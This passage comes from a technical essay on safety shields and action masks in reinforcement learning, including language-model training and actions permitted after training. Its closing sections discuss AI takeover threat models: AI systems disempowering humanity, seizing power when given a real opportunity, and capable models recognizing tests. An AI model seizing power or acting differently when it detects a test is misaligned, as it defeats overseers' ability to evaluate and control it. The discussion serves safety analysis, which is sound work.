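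This explanation fits the informed shield with the 50% threshold less well, because that shield let the agent take considerable risks, so the agent must have experienced some collisions. The agent's strategy may have mattered more. In the experiment that encouraged risks, all the agents trained with shields focused on cutting off the opponent, which means staying close to it. As on the cliff path, the shield had made a dangerous strategy rewarding.

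### Sudden switch-off and gradual fading

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) switched off shields during training and let the agents continue to learn. They used six tasks on small grids in which the agent sees only part of the situation. In Obstacle, for example, the agent has to find the exit of a maze with traps. Its exact position is uncertain, and it can observe only whether its current square is a trap or the exit. Other tasks involve avoiding patrolling robots or crossing a grid without running out of fuel.

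Because the agent's position is uncertain, a separate program, the state estimator, lists all the states the agent could be in. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state on that list. It also blocks actions that could lead to states from which the agent can't reach the goal. The training code applied the shield as an action mask, so switching it off removed the mask and let the agent take forbidden actions that could do harm.

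The main experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four training conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or faded it out, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode can contain at most one safety violation. The table gives averages over the six tasks, and the percentages assume 5,000 episodes for each count:

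| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
| Gradual fading | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

When the shield was suddenly switched off for the last 4,000 training episodes, the agents broke the safety rule in about 47% of them. After those episodes, their violation rate was still 10%. When the shield was faded out gradually, violations were rare during and after training, and the agents earned about as much reward as those that kept their shield.

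Fading gives the agent some of the experience it missed while the shield was always on. Suppose an agent would choose an unsafe action on 30% of its visits to a state if the shield were off. If the shield is on 90% of the time, the agent takes that action on 3% of its visits. Some of these choices cause violations, and the resulting low returns reduce the action's probability. By the time the shield is mostly off, the agent has largely stopped choosing the action. The agent has to cause some harm to learn this, so fading is suitable only where a few violations are tolerable. Carr and colleagues recommend it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

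In the experiment, switching the shield off suddenly led to about 70 times as many violations as fading it out. The missing experience alone doesn't explain this difference. If each violation halved the probability of the unsafe action, nine violations would reduce it from 30% to below 0.1%, whether the shield was faded out or switched off suddenly.

A likely reason is that a sudden switch-off also damages what the agent has already learned. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that follows it. When half of the episodes end in failure, many sensible actions are followed by a failure and so become less likely. The agent also reaches the goal less often, so it has fewer successes to learn from. With fading, most episodes still succeed, and the return from an occasional failure differs clearly from the usual return.

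An average of five violations could mean a few in every task or 30 in one task and none in the others. Carr and colleagues give the speed of fading only as a learning rate α, so it is unclear how long the shield remained mostly on. If it stayed on for much of training, the 27 violations are less impressive, though the low rate after training would still count in favor of fading.

Fading also can't teach an agent about actions it never chooses. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) documents this limit in language-model agents, reporting that when a useful behavior was rare in the training text, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. Under a faded shield, an unsafe action with a very low score may remain untried, which is harmless until the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where that action scores higher.

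### Replaced actions in a flying drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested removing a filter that replaces actions. Their agent controls the thrust of a simulated drone's four rotors, so its actions are continuous and there is no list of actions to mask. The filter simulates the next 20 time steps to check whether a command is safe. If it isn't, the filter changes the command as little as possible to keep the drone within its limits.

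The drone had to follow a figure-eight path for five seconds. At each of 250 steps it earned up to 1 point, depending on how close it was to its target position. The filter-trained agents learned with PPO, which credited the result of the corrected command to the agent's original command. To discourage reliance on the filter, the researchers subtracted a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction. They trained five agents for each setting and tested them from 100 starting positions:

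| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty for violations | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agents with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 did slightly better than the others with the filter on, but they could hardly fly the path without it. A return of 11.2 is an average of 0.045 points per step, which is what a drone would earn about 1.2 meters from its target. The agents with larger penalties kept their average return without the filter, but at a weight of 10 the spread of the results rose from 14 to 50, so some flights probably went badly.

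The size of the penalty matters because, without it, an unsafe command and its replacement lead to the same flight and the same reward, as in the equation from Oh and colleagues. At a weight of 0.1, a correction of size 0.3 reduces the reward by only 0.009 points per step, so the agent can rely heavily on the filter. At a weight of 10, the same correction reduces it by 0.9 points, almost all the reward available in a step, so the agent has to learn to give commands that the filter would leave unchanged.

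A drone could earn a high return while flying unsafely. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. Without the filter, all the agents violated the limits, including those that kept their full return. Larger penalties led to fewer violations. The agents trained without a filter earned more when they flew without one, partly because they could exceed the limits. They had violated the limits on 67% to 83% of their training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filter-trained agents.

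Adding a filter or shield only after training creates the opposite mismatch. The drone agents trained without a filter or penalty lost about 22 points when the researchers added a filter. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one after training. It notes that the strategies the second group had learned could conflict with the shield. In Snake, by contrast, the agent trained without a shield did about as well as the others when given one.

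### Why the results differ

In Snake, the agent trained without a shield was the safest once all the shields were off. In the grid tasks of Carr and colleagues, agents trained without a shield had twice as many violations as those whose shield was switched off suddenly, and about 200 times as many as those whose shield was phased out.

The most important difference is probably that the agents in the grid tasks kept learning after the shield was switched off. Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies, so their agents could not correct the values of actions that the shield had blocked. The 10% violation rate after a sudden switch-off in the grid tasks comes from agents that had trained for another 4,000 episodes. The 47% rate during those episodes is closer to what a fixed policy would produce, though it also reflects some relearning.

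The tasks also differed in how much an agent could learn without a shield. The unshielded Snake agent won 87% of its games. In several of the grid tasks, an unshielded agent rarely reached the goal, and a random policy in the Evade task reached it only about 1% of the time. The shield helped agents find the goal early, and what they learned remained useful after the shield was removed, so they could easily outperform unshielded agents that had barely learned the task. Even when unshielded training works reasonably well, it does not guarantee safety. Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agents learned to cross a slippery path but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

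The information available to the agents may also have affected the results. In the switch-off tests, the agents in the grid tasks still received the state estimator's list of possible positions as an input, so they could learn to recognize the situations in which the shield used to intervene. An agent that loses this information along with the shield might be unable to avoid the danger however long it trains.

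The choice of algorithm seems less important. The Snake experiments used value learning and the main grid experiments used policy gradients, but Carr and colleagues report that their main observations generally hold for the other algorithms they tried, including deep Q-learning.

Penalizing blocked actions worked better for the drone than for the Snake agents, at least as measured by return. The drone's penalty grew with the size of the correction, so the agent could learn from it how far a command was from a safe one. In Snake, every blocked direction had the same penalty, whether a collision was certain or only possible. The drone also flew the same path with and without the filter, whereas the Snake agents had adopted a strategy that depended on the shield.

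Two tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze Carr and colleagues' policies at episode 1,000, just before the shield is switched off, and count their violations without it. They could also let the Snake agents continue training after losing their shields, some suddenly and some gradually. If continued learning is the right explanation, the frozen agents should do badly and the Snake agents should catch up with the one that never had a shield.

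## Masks in the reinforcement learning of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The model scores its actions as a game agent's network does, but it has many more of them. The reasoning model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has 200,019 tokens to choose from at every step.

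After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader rates them, and training makes the tokens of the better responses more likely. Developers often prevent the model from choosing some tokens while it writes these responses, which amounts to an action mask. A learned refusal or an instruction not to use a tool is not a mask, because the model can still output the tokens in question, so training can adjust their scores directly.

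### A mask that depends on the model

The most common token mask comes from top-p sampling. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches p, and scales their probabilities up to sum to one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01. With p set to 0.97, the program keeps the first two and raises their probabilities to about 0.62 and 0.38. Top-k sampling is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.

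DeepSeek (2025) used such truncation while training DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, a model occasionally samples an extremely unlikely token, and training then reinforces or discourages that token. Microsoft AI saw foreign words appear in its model's reasoning as responses grew longer, and these mixed-language responses coincided with instability. It added a reward for staying in English, but found top-p sampling similarly effective against isolated foreign tokens.

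A top-p mask is based on the model's own scores, unlike the masks in μRTS and Craftax, which were based on the rules of the game. This limits how much probability the hidden tokens can have when the mask is removed. With p at 0.97, they have at most 3% in any state, even one that never came up in training. The masked Craftax agents, by contrast, gave a single invalid action a probability of 30% to 50%.

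A top-p mask also lets training correct some errors. If changes elsewhere in the network raise a hidden token's score far enough, the token enters the kept set. The model then samples it, and training can lower its score if the results are bad. A rule-based mask would keep hiding the token however high its score rose.

Small probabilities still add up over a long text. If the hidden tokens held 0.5% of the probability at every position, a 1,000-token response written without the mask would contain five of them on average, and fewer than 1% of such responses would contain none.

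### Where sampling and training disagree

One program, the inference engine, generates the responses, and another, the trainer, updates the weights. Problems can arise if only the inference engine applies the mask. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares responses to the same prompt. An update works as follows:

1. The inference engine computes the probabilities of all tokens, drops the unlikely ones and samples from the rest.
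2. A grader scores the finished response. The response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, and every token in the response receives this advantage. (Microsoft AI also divides by the group's standard deviation.)
3. As in PPO, the trainer multiplies the advantage by a clipped ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time.
4. If the trainer computes the current probability with a softmax over all tokens, the update also changes the scores of tokens that the inference engine had hidden.

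Suppose the model sampled the first of the four tokens above. The gradient for the hidden third token, before any weights have changed, depends on which probabilities the trainer uses:

| Probabilities in the ratio | Initial ratio | Gradient, advantage +1 | Gradient, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: all tokens; old: kept tokens | 0.97 | −0.019 | +0.019 |
| Both: all tokens | 1 | −0.020 | +0.020 |
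| Both: kept tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the hidden token's score rises after a bad response and falls after a good one, as with the naive gradient in μRTS. DeepSeek explains that the sampling policy and the trained policy then have different sets of actions, which violates the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilizes training. Microsoft AI reports that training could diverge within a few steps when the trainer kept adjusting the hidden tokens.

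It is not obvious why tokens with at most 3% of the probability cause so much trouble. Response length may be one reason. Microsoft AI gives every token in a batch equal weight, so if failed responses tend to be longer, more tokens have negative advantages than positive ones. The average update would then raise the masked tokens' scores, at up to 128,000 positions per response. If the model could sample those tokens, training would penalize them when they led to failure, but the mask prevents this.

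Clipping would do little to help here. In μRTS, it may have made the blocked actions less likely because they held a large share of the probability at first. Here the ratio starts at 0.97 or higher, well above Microsoft AI's lower clipping limit of 0.4.

### Replaying the mask

DeepSeek calls its solution "Keep Sampling Mask". The inference engine saves the set of kept tokens at every position, and the trainer applies the same mask to the current model. Both probabilities in the ratio are then computed over the same tokens, as in the standard method from μRTS, and the masked tokens' scores receive no gradient. The trainer has to use the saved mask because the current model might keep a different set of tokens. A mask computed from the current model could exclude the sampled token, which would make the ratio zero.

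Microsoft AI adopted the same method, setting the excluded scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and reports that this substantially reduced the divergence between policies during training. DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with the saved mask kept the model's language consistent. Neither company gives figures for these effects.

If Microsoft AI measured divergence with masked probabilities, some of the reduction could come simply from leaving differences among the hidden tokens out of the comparison. Both companies' models also contain many subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process each token, and the trainer reuses the experts that the inference engine chose. DeepSeek describes this as crucial for stability, so the stable runs cannot be attributed to mask replay alone.

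Replay also requires storing the masks. A mask with one bit for each of 200,019 tokens takes about 25 kilobytes per position, or more than 3 gigabytes for a response of 128,000 tokens. Saving only the kept tokens should take far less space, but the list grows with p. Microsoft AI chose p = 0.97 as a compromise, since a larger value allows more exploration but requires transferring more mask data.

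With replay, if one token has a probability of at least 97%, the mask keeps only that token. Its masked probability is then exactly 1, so no score receives a gradient and reinforcement learning can't directly make the model more or less certain at that position. The other tokens still share up to 3% of the probability, so without the mask the model will occasionally choose one.

### Training with the full vocabulary

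A simpler way to avoid the mismatch is not to truncate. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with p set to 1 and no top-k limit. Every token then has some chance of being selected, so the trainer needs no saved mask. They also evaluated the model with p set to 1, so training and testing used the same set of actions.

The KL divergence between the trainer and the inference engine stayed around 0.001. The experiment didn't include truncated sampling for comparison, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

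Even with full sampling, GRPO and a related algorithm both eventually collapsed, in one run each, when the inference engine received new weights only every eight training steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the instability to outdated responses and to numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer. Such training can therefore fail for reasons other than a missing mask in the trainer.

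### A fixed list of labels

Developers can also mask tokens by rule, for example to make a model's output follow a grammar or name a valid tool. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a mask while training a dialogue model, Qwen3-14B, with PPO. The model played a supportive friend, a fundraiser or a buyer haggling over a price. At each turn, it wrote a strategy label, such as "Question" or "Providing Suggestions", and then its reply.

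The model chose from 6, 8 or 13 labels, depending on the task. The program stored them in a trie, a tree whose branches spell out the permitted token sequences. While writing a label, the model could choose only tokens that continued one of these branches. The trainer computed the old and new label probabilities over the same restricted set, so there was no mismatch. The model could use its whole vocabulary for the reply itself.

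Reinforcement learning raised the average return from 0.582 to 0.624 in emotional support, from 0.420 to 0.460 in fundraising, and from 0.440 to 0.491 in bargaining. Ma and colleagues do not report a run without the trie, so one cannot tell from these figures how much the mask helped or what the model would do without it.

The model would probably still begin most turns with a valid label, because Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning on examples of a label followed by a reply. This habit would come from the fine-tuning, since the model got no extra reward for it while the trie was in place. Unlike a top-p mask, a trie sets no limit on the probability of the hidden tokens, so if the model gave a high probability to starting with an ordinary sentence, the trie would hide this without correcting it.

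### Scores that start from pretraining

In a game agent, the score of an always-masked action starts from random weights. In a language model, pretraining has already taught the network to score every token by how well it fits the preceding text. The main phase of Microsoft AI's pretraining, for example, used 30 trillion tokens. When the mask is removed, the model therefore scores the masked tokens as it learned to in pretraining, except for any changes reinforcement learning made to the weights that tokens share.

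An example with invented scores shows the difference. A model must start its turn with label A or label B, and a fixed mask blocks token C, which would start an ordinary sentence. A works better than B, so reinforcement learning raises A's score by 2 and lowers B's by 2.

| Situation | A | B | C | Chance of C without mask | Greedy choice without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 58% | C |
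| After training, C unchanged | 4 | 0 | 3 | 27% | A |
| After training, shared weights raise C | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 62% | C |
| Game agent, all scores start at 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 12% | A |

With the mask on, all three trained policies choose A about 98% of the time. Without it, the language model is more likely than the game agent to choose C because pretraining gave C a high score. Training reduced C's probability from 58% to 27% by making A more likely, without changing C's score. The third row shows how a change in shared weights can undo this reduction.

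Reinforcement learning can change a token's output score even if the mask hides that token everywhere. Microsoft AI's model uses the same weights to represent a token in its input and to score it as a possible output. A masked token can still appear in prompts, and if training adjusts how the model represents it there, its output score can change too. The game agents have no parallel to this effect.

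Microsoft AI's method lacks two of the other influences on masked scores. It uses no weight decay during reinforcement learning, and it controls entropy by adjusting a clipping limit instead of adding an entropy bonus to the loss.

It is unclear how far hidden scores move in practice. Microsoft AI uses a learning rate of only 0.000001, so 1,000 updates in the same direction would change a weight by roughly 0.001. But each output score is a sum over 6,656 features. If every feature had a size of 1 and every weight change pushed the score in the same direction, the score would shift by more than 6. Most changes probably cancel out, so the real shift should be much smaller. Still, a low learning rate doesn't guarantee that hidden scores stay close to their pretrained values.

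### Fine-tuning on masked responses

Later training can teach the model to avoid tokens that a mask previously blocked. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both train specialist models with reinforcement learning, train a single general model on the specialists' responses, and then apply further reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI also restarts long training runs by fine-tuning an earlier model on responses saved from the previous run.

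Fine-tuning of this kind normally uses a softmax over the whole vocabulary. For each token in a training example, the update raises that token's score and lowers all the others. In the four-token example, copying the first token lowers the third token's score by 0.02 times the learning rate. No negative advantages reverse these decreases, so they accumulate.

In responses sampled with top-p, no token was hidden at the position where it appears. Fine-tuning on these responses therefore trains a model's unmasked policy to imitate the masked one. As with the extra loss for job scheduling, this effect weakens as a hidden token's probability falls. The finished models may still perform better without truncation than a model straight out of masked reinforcement learning would.

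### What a removal test would compare

None of these training reports tests a model without the mask it was trained with. Microsoft AI ran its benchmarks with p at 0.97, the same value as in training, unless it stated otherwise. The model card for DeepSeek-V3.2, as reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V3.2*, recommends 0.95 for people who run the model themselves. Setting p to 1 removes the mask, so a basic test would be easy to run.

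Sampling unlikely tokens can harm any language model, even one trained without a mask, so a lower score without the mask would not by itself show that masked training caused the harm. Researchers would need to test three models, each with and without truncation: the model before reinforcement learning, the same model after masked training, and a copy trained on the full vocabulary. If removing the mask hurt the masked model more than the other two, masked training would be the likely cause. Researchers should run these tests before any fine-tuning on sampled responses, which could hide the difference.

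When the mask comes from a trie or a grammar, the most informative measurement would be the total probability of the blocked tokens at positions where the mask applies. Researchers can record this while the mask is on, as Zabounidis and colleagues did for "descend" in Craftax. Comparing it before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had changed the model's tendency to break the format. Researchers could then remove the mask and count valid outputs, once with sampling and once with greedy decoding.

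To test a tool mask, researchers could block the tokens that call one tool throughout reinforcement learning, while leaving the tool's description in the prompt. They would then remove the mask and compare how often the model calls the tool with how often it did before this training. They would also train a copy with the tool available to see what the model could have learned from using it.

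## Actions forbidden during training and permitted later

Sometimes a mask is removed because the forbidden action has become valid. For example, if a warehouse drops its rule against a supplier, its stock-ordering program may now buy from that supplier. The program has never done so before, and the supplier could be the cheapest available or could fail to deliver. How often the program orders from it on the first day depends on how training affected that action's score.

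### Three histories of one action

Suppose three versions of the ordering program differ only in how training treated this supplier. In the first, the mask blocked the supplier in every training state. In the second, the mask allowed the supplier for frozen food, where it did well, and blocked it for everything else. The third had no mask, but the system refused every order to the supplier and penalized the program.

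The program now has to buy canned goods, and the three established suppliers have scores of 4, −1 and −3. The new supplier's scores in the table are invented. The last column marks which results have been shown in experiments and which follow from the mathematics.

| History | Score | First-day probability | What the score reflects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masked | 0 | 1.8% | Initial weights and training on other actions | Derived |
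| Sometimes masked | 3 | 27% | How the supplier did with frozen food | Derived, with support from one game |
| Tried and penalized | −6 | 0.005% | Refusals and penalties under the old rule | Shown in games |

None of these probabilities reflects how well the supplier would deliver canned goods. All three would be unchanged if the supplier had gone bankrupt the day before.

In the simplest case, the score of an always-masked action stays at the average of all the scores. Its probability then cannot exceed an equal share, which is 1/43 in a list of 43 actions, because for a given average the softmax denominator is smallest when all scores are equal. Its probability falls as the program becomes more confident about the established suppliers.

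An action that was masked in only some states during training can have a high probability in those states as soon as the mask is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues found that masked Craftax agents gave "descend" a probability of about 0.5 to 1 where it was valid, and that the network's features were very similar where it was invalid. Much of the high score therefore probably carried over to the invalid states. If a rule change let the character dig through the floor anywhere, these agents would probably start doing so at once, although this is a conjecture. Digging would be a good choice only if descending were as useful there as it had been on ladders.

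Failed attempts have the opposite effect. In unmasked agents, the probability of "descend" fell below 0.0001, even though a failed attempt only used up a turn. Explicit penalties can also suppress useful behavior. On the smallest μRTS map, the agents that Huang and Ontañón trained with a penalty of 1 found their first reward after about 2,650 of 500,000 steps but were getting no reward by the end of training.

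Permitting the action also changes different things in these cases. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) defines a setting in which an agent gains or loses actions between tasks, but each action keeps the same effects and rewards. This describes a masked supplier, since the mask only kept the program from learning how good the supplier was. The definition excludes a penalized supplier because the same order that used to incur a penalty now brings goods, so the supplier's low score was correct until the rule changed.

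### Does the score show a hidden preference?

The score of a forbidden action may reflect a preference that the mask suppressed during training, depending on where the score came from.

If training never touched an action's weights, the action's score doesn't reflect whether the action is good. Suppose a purchasing program is trained with a mask that always blocks two suppliers, one cheap and one fraudulent. Swap their initial weights and repeat the training run with the same random draws. The program places the same orders and receives the same gradients, so the only difference at the end is that the two scores are swapped. The scores therefore can't indicate which supplier is the fraud. This argument requires that each action has its own weights and that no loss term acts on the unmasked probabilities.

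Such a score can still produce behavior that looks purposeful. Suppose the new supplier's score is 0. When the established suppliers score 4, −1 and −3, the program chooses the new one with a probability of 1.8%. In a state where the program is less certain and they score 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the probability is 23.5%. The difference comes entirely from what the program learned about the established suppliers, though an observer might conclude that the program turns to the new supplier when it distrusts the old ones.

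The claim is more reasonable when a score has carried over from related situations. The program learned that ordering from this supplier worked well for frozen food, and that score predicts what it will do with canned goods. But a score may also be high because the network doesn't distinguish between the two situations. For example, a masked Craftax agent that tries to descend in a corridor may not have detected that there is no ladder.

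The claim also has some force for pretrained language models. Their scores come from training on text that may have described the forbidden tool or many tools like it, so a high probability of calling the tool can reflect real information about what it does. However, pretraining trains a model to predict text, so the score reflects what usually comes next, which may not be what would work best. Until someone runs the removal tests, we can only guess how well the score predicts the model's behavior once the tool is permitted.

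Networks can also be designed to give untried actions informed scores. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a policy on one set of actions and evaluates it on another, giving it observations of each action, such as a video or a record of the states the action leads to. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) considers systems such as product recommenders, where new products keep arriving, and lets the agent infer the outcome of a new action from similar ones it has already taken. An ordinary masked network has only an output number for the new supplier and no description of it.

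### How quickly the agent takes up the action

If an action's score is bad when the action is first permitted, further training can correct it. The speed of the correction depends on the score itself, because the average update is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. An excellent action with a tiny probability therefore has a tiny gradient. When every state has its own separate scores, as in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the update is also proportional to the share of time the agent spends in that state.

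A choice between one old action and one new one shows what this does to the waiting time. Let p be the probability of the new action, Δ the amount by which its return is higher, and η the learning rate. An average update raises the new action's score by ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers the old action's score by the same amount. The new action's probability then grows by about

2ηΔ · p²(1 − p)²

per update. While p is small, this means that 1/p falls by about 2ηΔ each time, so the wait is roughly proportional to 1/p. The table assumes that ηΔ is 0.01 and uses 0.4 as an invented example of carry-over:

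| Starting probability | Average visits per try | Chance of a try in 100 visits | Updates until the agent prefers the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (carry-over) | 2.5 | almost 100% | 80 |
| 1/43 (equal share) | 43 | 90% | 2,500 |
| 0.0001 (suppressed) | 10,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

An agent may start using a previously masked action about 200 times sooner than a previously penalized one. The calculation covers this simple case, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Craftax, where unmasked agents needed more than 100 million frames to recover from their early failures with "descend", while masked agents had no such delay.

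The advantage can also disappear. An action with an average score gets at most an equal share of the probability, and if the best established action leads by 9.2, an always-masked action also has a probability of only 0.0001. A long list of actions has the same effect, since each of 10,000 equally likely actions starts with a probability of 0.0001, the same as the suppressed "descend". *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that in some problems, softmax training needs at least a number of steps proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region.

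Known guarantees are even weaker for suppressed actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, for a single repeated choice with exact gradients, the average reward after t updates is at most 5 / (t · c²) below the best possible, where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. Guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 0.1 would take about 92,000 updates if c is 1/43 and 5 billion if c is 0.0001. These are worst-case limits, and actual learning is usually much faster.

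Training can even make the new action less likely at first. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes a "gravity well", in which a mediocre action with a high probability gains more from an update than the best action does. Suppose the new supplier is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a good established supplier is worth 0.9 and has a probability of 70%, and a poor one is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. An average update raises the new supplier's score by 0.0004 times the learning rate and the good supplier's by 0.19 times the learning rate. The new supplier's probability therefore falls, even though it is the best choice, until the program has almost entirely stopped using the poor supplier.

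The delay can be far longer in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an environment where training can take exponentially long to find the best policy, even though the same action is best in every state that matters.

The training algorithm also matters for actions that were always masked. The past gradients of their weights were all zero, so with Adam's usual settings the first nonzero gradient can move such a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, even if the gradient is small. The first batch after such an action is permitted therefore has an unusually large influence, even if it contains no orders to the new supplier, because orders to the other suppliers also produce a gradient for the new supplier's score.

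It helps if the policy tries a newly permitted action quickly when a trial is cheap and its result is soon visible. The warehouse can place a few small orders with a supplier, and training will raise or lower the supplier's score according to what arrives. If earlier training had penalized orders from that supplier, the policy might not try it for months, even if it would have saved money from the first day.

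The same readiness is dangerous when one trial can do lasting damage. In 1,000 visits, an agent that gives an action a probability of 1/43 takes it about 23 times, whether the action is profitable or ruinous. If the probability is 0.0001, there is only a 10% chance that the agent takes it at all. A sometimes-masked action can be the most dangerous of the three, because the agent may choose it almost immediately based on experience from other states. Training lowers the action's score only after the harm has happened.

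### Experiments with growing action sets

Several studies start training with a small set of actions and add more later. Because the goal is faster learning, they continue training after each addition and don't focus on what the policy does when the new actions are first permitted.

*Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (Küble, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the warehouse example. Its agent explores simulated rooms and builds a graph of the objects it sees. In one training scheme using PPO, a mask initially allows 16 combinations of turning angle and step length, then 48, 160 and finally all 504. The mask sets the scores of the other actions to minus infinity, and the code computes entropy only over the allowed actions. The policy loss and the entropy bonus therefore give the blocked actions' scores no direct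 gradient.

Küble and colleagues use two kinds of output. One has a separate output for each of the 504 combinations of angle and length, so the 488 that are permitted later start with untrained output weights. The other chooses angle and length separately, so a newly permitted movement can combine a new angle with a length the agent has already practiced. Final performance can't be used to judge how useful the network's first scores for the new actions were, because the agent keeps learning in every stage. Researchers would have to record the probabilities of the new actions just as each stage begins.

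An older experiment did find a benefit from a growing action set. *Mix & Match* (Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in a 3D game world with two policies, a simple one with 9 actions and a larger one with 756. The agent acted from a mixture of the two, which started almost entirely simple and could shift toward the larger policy during training. These agents learned faster and ended with better scores than agents that used all 756 actions from the start.

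This experiment differed from simply removing a mask because an extra loss trained the larger policy to imitate the simple one, which lowers the probability of the 747 additional actions. Czarnecki and colleagues also tried a version that did not penalize the larger policy for using those actions, and it performed the same or worse. The agents evidently still benefited from the larger set despite the early suppression. One likely reason is that the additional actions were new combinations of familiar parts, such as turning while moving forward.

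Value-learning agents can prepare for a larger set of actions before they use it. In *Growing Action Spaces* (2019), agents control 50 to 100 units in the strategy game StarCraft. At first, all the units in a large group must take the same action, and later the groups become smaller. Anything that happens under the restricted rules could also happen under the freer ones, so the same data can train value estimates for both. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment in which an agent starts with a few coarse settings and later switches to a continuous range. In both papers, the new actions closely resemble the old ones.

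A direct test would freeze a policy, permit an action that its mask had always blocked, make that action useful and count how often the policy chose it. It would then resume training and compare how long the policy took to start using the action with how long an agent that had been penalized for it took. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### What tests under the mask cannot show

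More thorough testing before an action is permitted doesn't help predict how the policy will behave afterward if the mask stays on during the tests. Networks that differ only in the bias of an always-masked action must give identical results in every such test, however differently they would behave once the action is permitted.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith discusses a related problem at a much larger scale, with AI systems that could disempower humanity if they tried. Once a system has that ability, people's safety depends on what it chooses to do rather than on the limits of what it can do. Carlsmith also calls any action based on an assumption a "critical try" with respect to that assumption if being wrong would be disastrous. Removing a safety mask is a critical try because it relies on the assumption that the unmasked policy will choose acceptable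 actions.

People can still get such a step right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He is confident that his friend Bob, who has never had the chance to kill him, would not take it. That confidence is reasonable because Bob's behavior in other situations is evidence about his character. An agent's behavior under its mask provides no similar evidence about a weight that training left at its random initial value.

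Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that evidence of this kind is enough for very capable AI. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine testing a future dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still overpower him, so he never faces the choice he would have as a real dictator. Offering an AI a fake opportunity to seize power would work only if the system were weak enough to be fooled.

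*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to the example of an AI that could replace people with flattering puppets, an option that did not exist in training. It argues that an AI trained to follow instructions may keep following them when it gains such options. Its evidence is that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages.

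Masked training doesn't settle this disagreement. A language model would carry out a new plan with tokens it has used many times, so its behavior would come from trained scores, not untouched weights. The zero-gradient argument therefore doesn't show that good behavior will fail to carry over. But the Craftax results don't give us reason to expect that it will carry over either, since what seems to have carried over there was a habit useful only on ladders.

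### Logging scores and granting permission in stages

While the mask is on, developers can record the probability that each forbidden action would have without it. This distinguishes networks that behave identically under the mask. It also reveals very small probabilities, whereas sampling might take millions of attempts to find an action with a probability of one in a million.

If the network doesn't receive the mask as an input, its scores don't change when the action is permitted. The probability logged for a given state is then exactly the probability of the action in that state on the first day it is allowed. If the permission changes the network's input, for example by adding the new tool to a language model's prompt, the old log may no longer apply. Developers can list the tool in the prompt while still blocking it and record the scores again, but a sufficiently capable model might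 recognize the test. Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that predicting behavior from an AI's internal states requires a theory of how it thinks, and that nobody can fully test this theory before the real opportunity arises.

Even in simple cases, a log shows only how likely the agent is to choose an action, not whether the choice would be good. Logs also cover only the states that the agent reaches with its mask on, and using the new action may lead to states outside that set. For language models, the probability of a single token is weak evidence about a plan that spans thousands of tokens.

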